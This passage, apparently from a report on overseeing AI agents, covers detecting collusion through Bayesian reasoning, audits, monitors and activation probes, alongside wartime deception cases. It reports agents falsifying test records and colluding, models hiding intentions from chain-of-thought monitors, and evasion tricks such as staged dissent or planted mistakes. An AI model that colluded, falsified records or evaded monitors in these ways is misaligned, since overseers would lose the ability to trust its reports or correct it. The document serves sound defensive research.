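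Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the agents are coordinated and will all report "safe" whatever the truth is. Call this chance *c*. If the agents are coordinated, *n* "safe" reports are certain. If they are independent, which has probability 1 − *c*, all *n* report "safe" with probability 0.8ⁿ when the software is safe and 0.2ⁿ when it isn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore

[*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.8ⁿ] / [*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.2ⁿ].

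For five reports this comes to 0.395 / 0.100, or about 3.9, which is slightly less than the value for a single report from an agent known to be independent. The last column of the table covers a case discussed below, in which agents coordinate only when the software is unsafe.

| "Safe" reports, all agreeing | Certainly independent | 10% chance of coordination, whatever the truth | 10% chance of coordination, only if unsafe |
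|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 64 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 20 | about 1 trillion | 1.1 | 0.12 |

The ratio peaks at three reports. The first few reports mainly rule out bad luck, since three independent agents would all miss the problem less than 1% of the time. After that, the denominator can hardly shrink, because there is still a 10% chance that the agents are coordinated and would all report "safe" anyway. The numerator keeps shrinking because, even when the software is safe, five independent agents all get it right only a third of the time, and ten only 11% of the time. Coordination therefore becomes more likely as a unanimous run gets longer. An overseer who started out undecided about whether the software was safe should put the chance of coordination at 40% after five "safe" reports and 67% after ten.

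Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, worked out the same effect for police line-ups. Based on earlier experiments, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assumed that 1% of line-ups are so badly run that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, the probability of guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

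Gunn and colleagues call such a bias a "hidden failure state", and it can occur without dishonesty. For the five agents, *c* has to cover a broken tool that passes every program and a mistake that all the agents share, as well as a plot. The exact position of the peak shouldn't be taken literally, because the 1% and the 90% are assumptions, like the 10% here, and real biases come in degrees. The support for "safe" also falls more slowly when the agents are more accurate. If each is right 95% of the time, five "safe" reports favour "safe" by 8.0 to 1 and ten by 6.4 to 1.

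However accurate the agents are, no number of reports can favour "safe" by more than 1/*c*, or 10 to 1 in this example, because the top of the fraction can't exceed 1 and the bottom can't fall below *c*. For agents that are 80% accurate, cutting *c* to 1% raises the best achievable ratio from about 5 to about 36. An overseer with money for more agents would often do better to spend it on making the existing ones independent.

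The assumption that agents coordinate "whatever the truth" also favors the agents, because they have less reason to agree beforehand on "safe" if the software is safe. If the 10% applies only when the software is unsafe, the ratio falls below 1 at the eleventh report, and from then on each further "safe" report is evidence that the software is unsafe.

### Why honest copies agree

Copies of one model share the same learned parameters and differ only in what they read and in the random choices made while generating text. Five copies given the same instructions, code and tools will tend to overlook the same flaw. More randomness may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* cites research in which code written by one model varied less than the code it was trained on, and changing the randomness settings or the prompt did not fix this.

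Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. On one set of test questions, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, matched on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. An overseer who picked this pair for diversity would in effect have consulted one source. AI monitors have the same problem. A model used as a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, so its approval may amount to one more matching report rather than an independent check.

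Copies might also coordinate on purpose without any contact. An agent can predict fairly well what the other copies will do by working out what it would do itself. If reporting a flaw would deprive all five agents of their reward, each could conclude that the others will leave it out, and leave it out too.

Nobody appears to have documented a deception of this kind, but there is evidence for parts of it. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) cites an experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high together without a communication channel. However, those programs could adapt to one another because they interacted repeatedly, and five agents on separate copies of the software can't do that. In the July incident, many agents with impossible tasks tried to cheat through the same internal service before they noticed that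 other agents were using it. Greenblatt also mentions a different message board that agents set up about five hours before the main one. Agents evidently found the same ways of cheating independently, but producing the same detailed false story would be harder.

Copies can coordinate this way only on choices that every copy can predict. They can't use it to pass on information that only one of them has received, or to divide up work unless something already distinguishes them. If several copies report information that only one of them received, that is therefore still evidence of contact.

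### Comparing reports with an honest baseline

An overseer should first trace each report back to the observation behind it, to find out which agent ran the test, on which copy of the software, and what the result was. Reports that rest on the same test count as one. The overseer then has to compare the reports to see whether they are more alike than honest reports would have been, since honest copies also resemble each other.

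To trace a report, the overseer reads the agents' transcripts together, because a message that one agent sends should appear in the transcript of the agent that receives it. As *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out, this works only for agents the overseer controls. If another company runs some of the agents, the trail may end at a message whose sender the overseer can't examine. The overseer should then treat reports that depend on that message as having an unknown origin.

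**Timing.** Agents that start together will often finish together, so a coincidence in time means little without a baseline. To estimate one for the agents on the German wiki, Murtuza tried collecting pairs of edits made to the same page within 24 hours, counting how many pairs came from two different agents, then shuffling the agents' names among the edits many times to see what count chance would produce. The first attempt's highly significant result (*p* ≈ 0.0005) was an artefact, because the program had already discarded every pair made by a single agent. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs therefore came from different agents, and no shuffle could have produced a higher count.

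With the error fixed, 88.6% of 27,162 pairs came from different agents, significantly fewer than expected by chance. The main pattern was agents making several edits in a row to their own pages. Surviving messages show that these agents were in contact with each other, but an overseer who had only the timing would have had no reason to suspect them.

Shared surroundings can also produce coincidences. Adding eight busy pages, including the wiki's front page, increased the number of pairs twentyfold. Agents under 53 different names restored pages that the moderator had deleted. Murtuza treats this as many agents persisting independently, though it could look like an organised campaign. An overseer should therefore check what happened just before several agents acted alike. If all five change their verdict after a tool update, the update is a likely cause, whereas contact is more likely if they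 change it after one of them writes a file and the others open it.

Agents may not use the words an overseer expects. Murtuza first searched the wiki for ordinary terms such as "message" and "reply" and found 33 edits. A sample of the posts showed that the agents preferred words like "relay" and "cohort", and a search for these found 4,320 edits, nearly a third of the total. A person then has to read some of the matches, since honest agents working on the same task may share its jargon.

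**Shared errors.** A shared error is stronger evidence of coordination when honest agents would rarely make it. In the Colombian law test described earlier, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Even if coordinated agents always gave matching wrong answers, a match on such a question would favour coordination by only 1/0.87, or 1.15 to 1. Under the same assumption, a match on a false detail that honest agents would share one time in a hundred would favour coordination by 100 to 1.

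*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a way to set the baseline. For each pair of models, it multiplies the chance that both are wrong when at least one is by how often the wrong answers of all the other models match on the same question. This accounts for questions where one wrong answer is especially tempting. An overseer could do something similar by giving the task to fresh copies that can't reach each other. If the isolated copies make the same mistake as often as the original five, the mistake isn't evidence of contact. But the five reports would still deserve less weight, because they share a weakness.

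Five independent agents that are each right 80% of the time will all agree in only about 33% of cases. They should all agree on ten comparable jobs in a row only about once in 70,000 times, so if they do, at least one of these assumptions is probably wrong. The jobs may be easier than the overseer thought, the agents may be more accurate, their errors may be shared, or they may be coordinating. The overseer can't tell which from the amount of agreement alone.

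Gunn and colleagues describe a rule of ancient Jewish law that treated unanimity as a warning. If all 23 judges on a court condemned a defendant, the court acquitted him. The same reasoning applies to the five agents. If four report "safe" and one reports "unsafe", the ratio in favour of "safe" is 64 to 1, compared with only 3.9 to 1 if all five report "safe", because the coordinated agents in this example never disagree.

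Deceivers who know this can arrange a disagreement, much as the Twenty Committee took care that its spies' reports were not too alike. If half of all coordinated groups had one member dissent, the 64 would fall to 7.5. A dissenting report should count for more when it names a fault that somebody can check, because a deceiver gives up almost nothing by making a vague objection.

### Auditing groups with Colosseum

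An overseer can also look at who benefits from what the agents do. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for auditing groups of agents on cooperative tasks with an explicit score. In one task, the agents divide up software jobs. Each agent has skills and working hours that the others can't see. The agents discuss the jobs on a shared channel, and then each takes one job or none. The group gains points for jobs taken, especially urgent ones, and loses points for cost and duplicated work.

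Because the scoring is explicit, the researchers can calculate what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently. An agent's regret is the best reward it could have had, given what the others chose, minus the reward it got. For a suspected coalition,

coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the coalition.

If the other agents each missed out on four points and the coalition's members each missed out on one, the coalition's advantage is three. A language model also reads the agents' messages and scores them for collusion from 0 to 5. Comparing the two measures distinguishes agents that plan to collude and do it, agents that only talk about it, and agents that gain at the others' expense without sending suspicious messages.

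The main experiment gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel. The researchers did not tell the pair to collude, and they presented the private channel in the same way as the public one. They compared each run with one that had no private channel. In another version, they told the pair to maximise their joint reward.

With the private channel alone, the pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models tested, but about half would show some rise even if the channel made no difference. The average rise across all 19 was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may have had no effect on the advantage. The collusion score for the pair's messages rose by an average of 0.51, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71, and by at least a point in two models. When the pair had instructions to favour themselves, their advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models, and the message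 score rose by at least a point in 15.

The private channel changed what agents wrote to each other but had no detectable effect on what they did. Even the change in writing may be fairly innocent. In one example from this condition, an agent suggests that it and its partner avoid taking the same job, as a good colleague would. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more room to talk. Their statement that most models show a propensity to collude is stronger than these results support.

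The models differed, although none of those described here is among today's leading ones:

- GPT-4.1-mini is the best case for collusion in actions. Over 50 pairs of runs, a private channel raised the pair's advantage by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. The researchers chose this model for the longer test because it had scored high in the first one, so the result needs repeating.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote short, direct messages, and its collusion score did not change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote at greater length, was readier to coordinate and scored higher.
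- Claude Opus 4.6 had a consistently low advantage in all three of the study's tasks, even with instructions to favour the pair.
- Kimi K2, when told to collude, made plans but often didn't carry them out. It passed up better choices even when the colluding agents moved first.

Larger models generally gained less advantage than smaller ones. Across the 19 models, the rise in advantage was not significantly correlated with the rise in the message score (*r* = −0.24). Reading messages is therefore a poor substitute for checking actions, at least in these tasks. An overseer who relied on messages alone would worry about Kimi K2's plans and might miss a pair that gained an advantage without revealing it in their messages.

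This method would be hard to apply to the five agents checking software. Colosseum requires a task with a known score, and the auditor has to know which agents form the suspected coalition. Five agents can form 25 coalitions of two to four members, and testing all of them would produce some apparent advantages by chance. If all five are colluding, there are no other agents to compare them with. The method is better suited to testing a model before use than to judging whether a particular set of reports is honest.

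### How much behavioural monitors catch

Newer studies test whether monitors can spot collusion from what agents do and say in public, without reading their private messages. The detection rate means little unless the study also measures how often monitors wrongly flag honest groups, ideally ones that look suspicious.

In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) had groups of three to eight agents discuss a case for four rounds and then vote. In some groups, a hidden subset had instructions to push through the option the evidence did not support. The comparison groups included agents that coordinated honestly in private, agents that openly stated a preference, and agents that received the instructions to collude but refused.

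A rule that only looked for votes for the colluders' option separated colluding groups from the rest almost perfectly after the vote, but detected nothing before it. The rule also requires knowing which option the colluders want, and an overseer with five "safe" reports doesn't know whether "safe" is the honest answer or the planned one. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the option in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman's best monitor based on the agents' public positions caught only 5% of attempts when set to raise false alarms on 1% of the comparison groups. Monitors that read the agents' internal activity caught more, but they have other problems.

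Other monitors also miss many cases when they have to keep false alarms low. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 combinations of monitors and conditions on agents that had secretly identified each other as partners. In 31 of those combinations, the monitor caught fewer than half of the cases at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

The results look better when the monitor can read the private channel. In 40 pairs of Colosseum runs, a monitor that published any private coordination it found cut the coalition's average advantage from 3.8 to 0.4. But the researchers tried this only on agents they had told to collude, so they could not measure the monitor's false-alarm rate. The monitor's instructions also treat any private agreement about who takes which job as coordination, so it could flag two honest agents avoiding duplicate work.

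A weak monitor may still help an overseer decide where to look. If it catches 5% of attempts at collusion and raises false alarms on 1% of honest groups, an alarm multiplies the odds of collusion by 5. The absence of an alarm multiplies the odds of honesty by only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, so an overseer should be almost as worried about a group the monitor has passed as about one it has never examined.

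## Reading channels the deceivers do not control

An overseer who can't trust five matching reports will usually learn more from one piece of outside evidence than from a sixth report. Suppose again that there is a 10% chance the agents will all report "safe" whatever the truth is. Five "safe" reports then favour "safe" by 3.9 to 1, and five more "safe" reports lower the ratio to 2.0 to 1. Instead of collecting those extra reports, the overseer could check a test log that is right 80% of the time and that no agent can alter. If the log also points to "safe", the ratio rises to about 16 to 1, higher than any number of reports could take it. If the log points to "unsafe", it cancels out all five reports.

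A deceiver can spoil a channel it doesn't control. German aircrews photographed England in 1944, but the British knew what the crews could see and put dummy landing craft in view. The most valuable channel is one that the deceiver doesn't control and doesn't know the target is reading, because the deceiver has no reason to prepare what appears in it.

### How Ultra let the British check their story

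The British had such a channel in Ultra, their name for intelligence from the enemy's most secure ciphers. Masterman could say little about it in 1972, because Britain kept it secret until 1974. Code-breakers at Bletchley Park broke the Abwehr's hand cipher in December 1940 and its version of the Enigma cipher machine a year later. Garbo's handlers in Madrid passed his reports to Berlin by radio, and the British could read those messages.

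Decrypted German messages, known as Ultra, were better evidence than anything the Germans told the double agent Garbo. A handler who suspected a spy might go on praising him in order to use him against the British, but was unlikely to keep pretending in a secret message to Berlin. Ultra therefore gave the planners their most reliable sign of whether Berlin believed a story. But it had gaps, because the German army in France sent many of its messages by landline, which the British could not intercept.

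The British would have lost Ultra if the Germans had found out about it, so they tried to make each action based on it appear to have another cause. Before they attacked a supply convoy in the Mediterranean, for example, they often sent an aircraft to "discover" it. The Germans investigated Enigma's security several times and blamed their losses on spies, radar or direction-finding. But the British could also lose access through a routine security improvement. In February 1942 German submarines in the Atlantic began to use an Enigma machine with an extra rotor, and Bletchley Park could not read their messages for about ten months.

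The same kind of access would have exposed the British deceptions. Case officers and planners wrote to one another about which spies they controlled and what story each should tell. A German who read those papers would not have needed to find flaws in the spies' reports.

The Germans had a source like this in North Africa from late 1941 until the end of June 1942. They read the reports that Colonel Bonner Fellers, the American military attaché in Cairo, sent to Washington about British forces and plans. Fellers was trying to inform Washington accurately, so the Germans received information that no British deceiver had shaped. Ultra helped the British discover the leak. When the British planted their false map of the desert two months later, Rommel could no longer check it against Fellers's reports, though Fellers might never have heard of the map.

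### How India learned what the satellites could see

In December 1995 American satellites photographed what looked like preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Indian desert. The American ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed satellite images to Indian officials to persuade them to stop, and India did not test. But the images also gave the Indians a better idea of what the satellites could see and which signs had alerted the Americans.

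India used that knowledge in 1998 to hide its preparations for nuclear tests. Its engineers did much of the work at night and returned heavy equipment to the same places by morning, so that satellite pictures looked the same from day to day. Scientists visited the site in army uniform. India tested five devices on 11 and 13 May, and American intelligence gave no warning, partly because of this concealment. A review led by Admiral David Jeremiah also blamed the assumption that India's new government would not do what it had promised in its election manifesto.

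Using the images in 1995 made the satellites less useful, but it may still have been the right decision, since it probably helped delay the tests by more than two years. Spies can reveal the same secrets without the consent of the country they spy on. Bruce describes an American study from 1982–83 of Soviet spy cases in which major secrets about satellite photography and signals collection had leaked.

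A channel that the deceiver knows about can still be useful if the target keeps old records. The Soviet Union disguised two underground command centres near Moscow as research facilities, which fooled analysts studying satellite images. In the early 1980s, a US Air Force group compared ten years of images for anomalies and changes and worked out what the sites were for. To prevent this, the Soviets would have had to keep all the images consistent for a decade. Overseers of AI agents can similarly keep old transcripts and recheck them when better monitors are available. An agent will find it harder to prepare for a monitor that doesn't exist yet than for checks it knows about.

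### What agents write when they reason

An agent's chain of thought is somewhat like the radio messages from Madrid to Berlin, because the agent writes it to get its work done and not mainly to persuade the overseer. This made it excellent evidence in July 2026. The agents put great effort into falsifying the record of their actions, but Greenblatt reports that they didn't seem interested in changing the record of their reasoning. A scorer with the full transcript would have seen both. One agent, though, wrote that its thoughts "aren't necessarily logged".

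The reasoning could therefore expose a false entry right next to it. After the test produced the output "SPOOFTEST", the agent noted excitedly that the false output had replaced the real one.

Even so, the reasoning was sometimes hard to read. The investigators marked phrases whose meaning they had to guess and left out one passage about a falsification technique because even a paraphrase would have given "a false sense of precision".

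Agents may also collude without writing down why. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, reran the game in which two agents approve each other's work without being able to check it. At least one agent colluded in 229 of 480 rounds, but an AI judge that read the agents' explanations and reflections found reasoning about collusion in only two of those rounds. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may simply have judged badly. Mohsin and Rahman, however, studied episodes that the game's original researchers had released, and a classifier that only counted words detected the collusion fairly well because the agents discussed it openly in their channel. The two teams used different runs and read different parts of them, so an overseer shouldn't assume either result is typical.

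### How training can teach concealment

Greenblatt and the METR investigators aren't sure why the July agents ignored the risk that a scorer would read their reasoning. They suggest training as a possible cause, since OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought. The agents may also have got the idea from the published paper on the test. If training is the cause, different training could make agents more guarded.

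The most direct way to do this would be to penalise a model for bad reasoning. Suppose a model earns 10 points for cheating successfully on an impossible task and 0 for admitting failure. A monitor reads its reasoning, catches 80% of the cheating that the model plans openly, and deducts 20 points each time. Cheating openly now earns 10 − 0.8 × 20 = −6 points on average, so training discourages it. But cheating without mentioning it in the reasoning still earns 10. If the model ever does this, training will reinforce it.

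Baker and colleagues at OpenAI observed this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). A limited amount of training against a chain-of-thought monitor reduced cheating, but with more training the model kept cheating and hid its intentions from the monitor. Like the photographs that Wisner showed in Delhi, the penalty can stop the behaviour for a time, but it also shows the other side what gave them away.

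One precaution is to keep the monitor's verdicts out of the model's reward. An overseer can use the reasoning to decide where to look, then correct the fault based on what the agent did, much as the British sent an aircraft to spot a convoy they already knew about from decrypted messages before attacking it. This reduces the pressure to conceal but doesn't remove it. If developers repeatedly discard versions of a model whose reasoning looks bad, they may still select for concealment, though more slowly than if they trained on the verdicts.

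Agents can also learn about checks by reading, as the July agents did. Rose and colleagues warn that models may come across any public research on monitoring, in training or through web searches. Developers can therefore hardly keep the existence of chain-of-thought monitoring secret.

### Probes for collusion

The other candidate is a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers can train a probe on activations from agents that colluded and agents that didn't, then use it to score new agents for signs of collusion. Activations should be harder to fake than messages, because an agent doesn't produce them for a reader to see.

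Rose and colleagues trained their probes on 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents chooses between two options. In half of the runs, two of the agents had instructions to push through the worse option and could first make a plan in private. The researchers then tested the probes, without retraining them, on two sets of new tasks:

- In a blackjack game, one agent counts cards and tells its partner through ordinary table talk when to bet more. The pair invents a new code for each of 20 games.
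- Six other kinds of task include letting a flaw through code review, manipulating a share price and slanting the news.

The probe gives each agent a score, but the question is whether the group contains colluders. Rose and colleagues tried five ways to combine the agents' scores or activations. The simplest, Peak Suspicion, takes the highest score. Deception Split ranks the four scores from *s*₁, the highest, to *s*₄ and compares the top pair with the bottom pair:

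(*s*₁ + *s*₂)/2 − (*s*₃ + *s*₄)/2.

Scores of 3, 3, 0 and 0 give a split of 3. If all four agents collude and each scores 3, the split is 0 and the rule misses them, while Peak Suspicion still gives 3. But one odd agent can trigger a false alarm under Peak Suspicion. Rose and colleagues know of no rule that is best for every number of colluders and every strength of signal, and none of the five was best throughout their experiments.

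The table gives their results for the Qwen3 model. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column comes from the game of mutual approval, where nobody told the agents to collude.

| Rule | What it uses | Blackjack | Six other tasks | No instruction to collude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
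| Peak Suspicion | The highest score | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Deception Split | The gap between the top and bottom pairs | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Asymmetry Probe | The average and spread of the scores | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Sorted Concatenation | All the agents' activations, ranked by score | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Activation Alignment | How similar the agents' activations are | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

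The blackjack result is impressive because the text contained so little evidence of collusion. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports that Claude Sonnet 5, when told to look for suspicious behaviour, marked every game as collusion, including the honest ones. The best rule reached at least 0.99 in this game on all four models tested.

The other tasks were harder. The best rule's average ranged from 0.93 on Llama 3.1 to 0.72 on GPT-OSS, the smallest model. An overseer also needs few false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best rule on Llama caught only 38% of the colluding runs. That figure is rough because there were only 36 honest runs, so a 1% limit allowed no false alarms.

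Larger groups made detection harder again. With eight Qwen3 agents, two of them colluding, the best rule scored about 0.64 on the six tasks other than blackjack, down from 0.88 with groups of four. The blackjack results stayed near 1. An overseer of a thousand agents can't assume that either result would hold.

### Detecting the instruction instead of the decision

In Rose and colleagues' main experiments, all of the colluders and none of the honest agents were told to collude, so a probe could score perfectly just by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman tested for this by adding agents that received the same instruction but refused to follow it.

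A probe trained with Rose and colleagues' method could not distinguish the colluders from the refusers (AUROC 0.46). Another published detector, which Mohsin and Rahman had to rebuild because its code wasn't available, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. Both methods mostly detected which agents had received the instruction.

Mohsin and Rahman then trained a better probe, whose honest examples included refusers. It caught 86% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate and separated colluders from refusers perfectly. But the refusers' instructions included a sentence saying they had decided not to take part, so the probe could have been detecting that sentence. When the researchers removed the instructions and private messages and had the model reprocess the same public messages, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61.

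Part of that drop may have come from giving the probe an unfamiliar kind of input. On a code-review task and on two other models, the AUROC with the instruction removed was between 0.75 and 0.80, so the instruction accounted for most but not all of the signal. The probe also flagged 59% of runs in which agents had the instruction but never acted on it.

The other two pitfalls follow from the vote-counting rule and the colluders' public silence, both described earlier. A probe that scores a discussion after the vote may only be detecting the result. A probe may also outperform monitors of the public discussion only because the colluders said little there.

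Mohsin and Rahman looked for the decision itself by giving agents the same prompt and letting each choose whether to join the scheme. A probe trained on these choices distinguished joiners from refusers very well in new scenarios (0.98). It was less accurate on the original colluders and refusers after the researchers removed the instructions (0.73). The best version caught 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Its worst false alarms were groups that coordinated honestly in private, and training it on more joiners did not help.

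A probe that detects instructions could still be useful to an overseer who can't see everything an agent has read. In July, agents picked up assignments from a message board that nobody at OpenAI had set up. A probe might have revealed that many of them had received an instruction from somewhere else, though it would probably also have flagged the few that read the board and refused to take part.

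Mohsin and Rahman also trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights instead of stating it in a prompt. The instruction-detecting probe ranked these agents above honest ones almost perfectly (0.995). At its usual threshold, however, it falsely flagged 21% of runs with agents trained on honest replies and 28% of runs with the unmodified model. This suggests that the probe detects the collusive goal itself, whatever its source, but it may instead be detecting some other trace of the training.

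### How much weight a probe can bear

To test whether a probe detects deception that nobody requested, researchers need examples in which they know the model deceived. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that such examples are lacking. A false statement may be a mistake or part of a role the model is playing, so a researcher has to know what the model believed and was trying to do before labeling it deception. Instructing models to collude avoids this difficulty, but a probe may then detect the instruction rather than the deception. The game of mutual approval has no such instruction, and three of Rose and colleagues' five rules did no better than chance on it. Mohsin and Rahman's probe also scored 0.50 on the released episodes of that game.

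Agents may be able to influence their activations too. When Mohsin and Rahman warned all the agents that a monitor was reading their internal state, the share of attempts it caught fell from 87% to 71%. When they also told the colluders to evade it, the share fell to 55%. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss, because the warnings had lowered all the agents' scores. Mohsin and Rahman did not train agents to beat the probe. If a developer penalised agents in training based on a probe's results, training would favour any internal state that the probe missed, the same problem that arises with visible reasoning.

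Only those with access to a model's activations can use these tools. A developer has that access to its own models, and so does anyone who runs a model with public weights. A company that rents agents from a developer normally has to rely on the developer to run the probes and report the results.

In "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reaches a similar judgment about related tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools, but the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

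Probes can still help an overseer choose which transcripts to read. An alarm from Mohsin and Rahman's best decision probe would multiply the odds of collusion by 45, compared with 5 for their monitor of public positions. The absence of an alarm would multiply the odds of honesty by only 1.8, which is too little to justify releasing the software without other checks. The probe's figures assume that its false-alarm rate holds on the overseer's task. When Mohsin and Rahman moved their instruction-detecting probe between committee votes and code review without adjusting it, a threshold set for 1% false alarms produced between 2.5% and 4%. An overseer should therefore reset the threshold using honest runs of the new task, which doesn't require examples of collusion.

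## Finding inconsistencies by tests and separate questioning

Monitors and probes can suggest which agents to examine, but an overseer has to find out whether those agents' story is true. One way to do this is to look for incongruities, which are details that do not fit the story or required details that are missing. Barton Whaley believed that every deception contains at least one incongruity.

### Why an imitation always differs from the original

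Whaley developed this theory with Jeff Busby, a magician. *Cyber Counterdeception* (Heckman and Stech, 2014), a chapter on detecting deception in computer networks, reports that others credit the theory to R. V. Jones, a physicist who ran British scientific intelligence during the Second World War. Jones came to the idea partly through practical jokes, which he thought depended on creating an incongruity.

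The argument has three premises:

1. A real thing has a very large number of characteristics.
2. An imitation can share many of them but not all, because a copy that matched in every respect would be the real thing.
3. Someone who knows the real thing well can recognise a difference on seeing it.

If all three are true, a target can in principle detect any deception, whichever of Whaley's six methods the deceiver uses. The weak point is the phrase "on seeing it". Five agents that invent a test result use no computing time on the test, unlike five that ran it, but an overseer who receives only their reports can't see that difference.

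Jones's answer was to examine the same thing through several channels. A telephone hoax works because the victim can only hear the caller, and it would often fail if the victim could also see them. Suppose each of five channels has an independent 30% chance of revealing a mistake by the deceiver. A target who watches one channel misses the deception 70% of the time, but watching all five reduces that to 17% (0.7⁵).

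More channels also produce more false leads. Heckman and Stech point out that faulty sensors, corrupted data, unusual users and analysts' own errors all cause anomalies, so an analyst has to know what normal activity looks like. They suggest looking at how the anomalies are distributed, because those caused by a planned deception are more likely than innocent ones to recur and to serve the opponent's purpose.

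Jones and Whaley thought a careful analyst has the advantage over a deceiver, while Heuer thought the deceiver does. Both views could be right, since a deception may be detectable in principle and still fool nearly everyone in practice. Whaley hoped computers would help by alerting analysts to suspicious patterns. Programs that look for anomalies on computer networks are now common, but according to *Toward Practical Cyber Counter Deception*, deception there is still widespread and increasingly effective.

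### The missing checks from the Netherlands

In March 1942 the Germans arrested Huub Lauwers, a Dutch radio operator in The Hague. Lauwers worked for Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE), which supported sabotage and resistance in occupied countries. Major Hermann Giskes of the Abwehr made him keep transmitting to London under German control. This began the Englandspiel, or "England game", which lasted until 1944.

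SOE gave each operator a security check, an agreed peculiarity to include in genuine messages and leave out after capture. Lauwers's check was a deliberate mistake in every sixteenth letter. After his capture, he persuaded the Germans that his check was something else, left out the real one and waited for London to notice. London replied as if nothing was wrong and told him to expect another spy.

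The Germans were waiting when the man landed. They went on to capture more than 50 spies, many in the same way, and killed most of them. At one point they ran about 14 radio links with London.

Officers in London noticed that checks were missing, but they blamed carelessness, haste or poor reception. These explanations were plausible because genuine operators did forget their checks, and some messages were too garbled to show whether a check was there. But a forgetful operator should remember his check some of the time, and Lauwers left his out repeatedly. Heckman and Stech call this mistake misattribution, in which the analyst sees the anomaly but attributes it to an error in collecting or processing the information.

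A careless reply can also help the deceiver. In 1943 SOE's French section reportedly scolded another captured operator for forgetting his second check, and from this the Germans learned that he had kept one back. An overseer who finds that an agent has failed a hidden check should likewise not tell the agent which one.

Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, became suspicious because the Dutch messages contained too few errors. Operators enciphered by hand, often in danger and in a hurry, and made so many mistakes that Marks had staff working to read messages that would not decipher. The Dutch operators hardly ever sent such a message. In his memoir, *Between Silk and Cyanide* (1998), Marks says he concluded that they were working without the usual pressure because the Germans controlled them.

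If one in ten messages from a genuine operator can't be deciphered, a run of 50 without a failure will happen only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). A long run of perfect messages was therefore a good clue, although one perfect message would be almost no evidence.

Marks also describes a test in which a British operator ended a transmission with "HH", short for "Heil Hitler", which German operators used to sign off, and immediately got "HH" back. Marks published his account more than fifty years later, so the clues may look clearer in it than they did at the time. He didn't persuade the people running the Dutch operations. Two prisoners escaped in August 1943 and got word to London from Switzerland, but the Germans had sent a message that the two were working for the Gestapo, and the British locked them up when they reached England.

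For an overseer, the closest equivalent to Marks's clue is a transcript without mistakes. Honest agents mistype commands, open the wrong file and abandon approaches that don't work. If five long transcripts contain none of this, somebody should check whether the work took place. The overseer needs a recent baseline from the same model on similar tasks, since newer models may make fewer mistakes. Agents that know the baseline can defeat this check by adding a few mistakes.

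### What ten years of photographs revealed

The US Air Force analysts who exposed the disguised Soviet command centres near Chekhov and Sharapovo relied on the ten-year comparison of satellite images described earlier. Bruce mentions no defector or agreed warning signal that helped them.

London had judged the missing checks mostly one at a time, and each had an innocent explanation. Such explanations are harder to sustain over a long series of observations. In an invented example, a heap of earth beside a laboratory may mean a new basement, but a basement would not explain trucks removing earth for six years. The overseer of the five agents could likewise consider their excuses together. One missing log may be a technical fault, but if logs keep going missing from the same part of the software, a technical fault should also affect other parts or have a cause that somebody can find.

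Waiting for a pattern to emerge is slow. The Soviet Union began building deep underground facilities in the late 1940s, and the Air Force group did its analysis in the early 1980s. An overseer who has to decide within days will have to produce evidence by asking questions or running tests.

### Why separate questions strain a shared story

The Greek version of the Book of Daniel contains an early example of separate questioning. Two elders accuse a woman named Susanna of meeting a lover under a tree. Daniel separates them and asks each which tree it was. They had agreed on the accusation but not on this detail, so one says a mastic and the other an oak.

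Witnesses to a real event can answer unexpected questions by recalling what happened. When liars are asked something they didn't prepare for, each must invent an answer without knowing what the others will say, then stay consistent with it in later questioning. The questioner should ask about details that an honest witness would remember and for which liars would be unlikely to guess the same answer.

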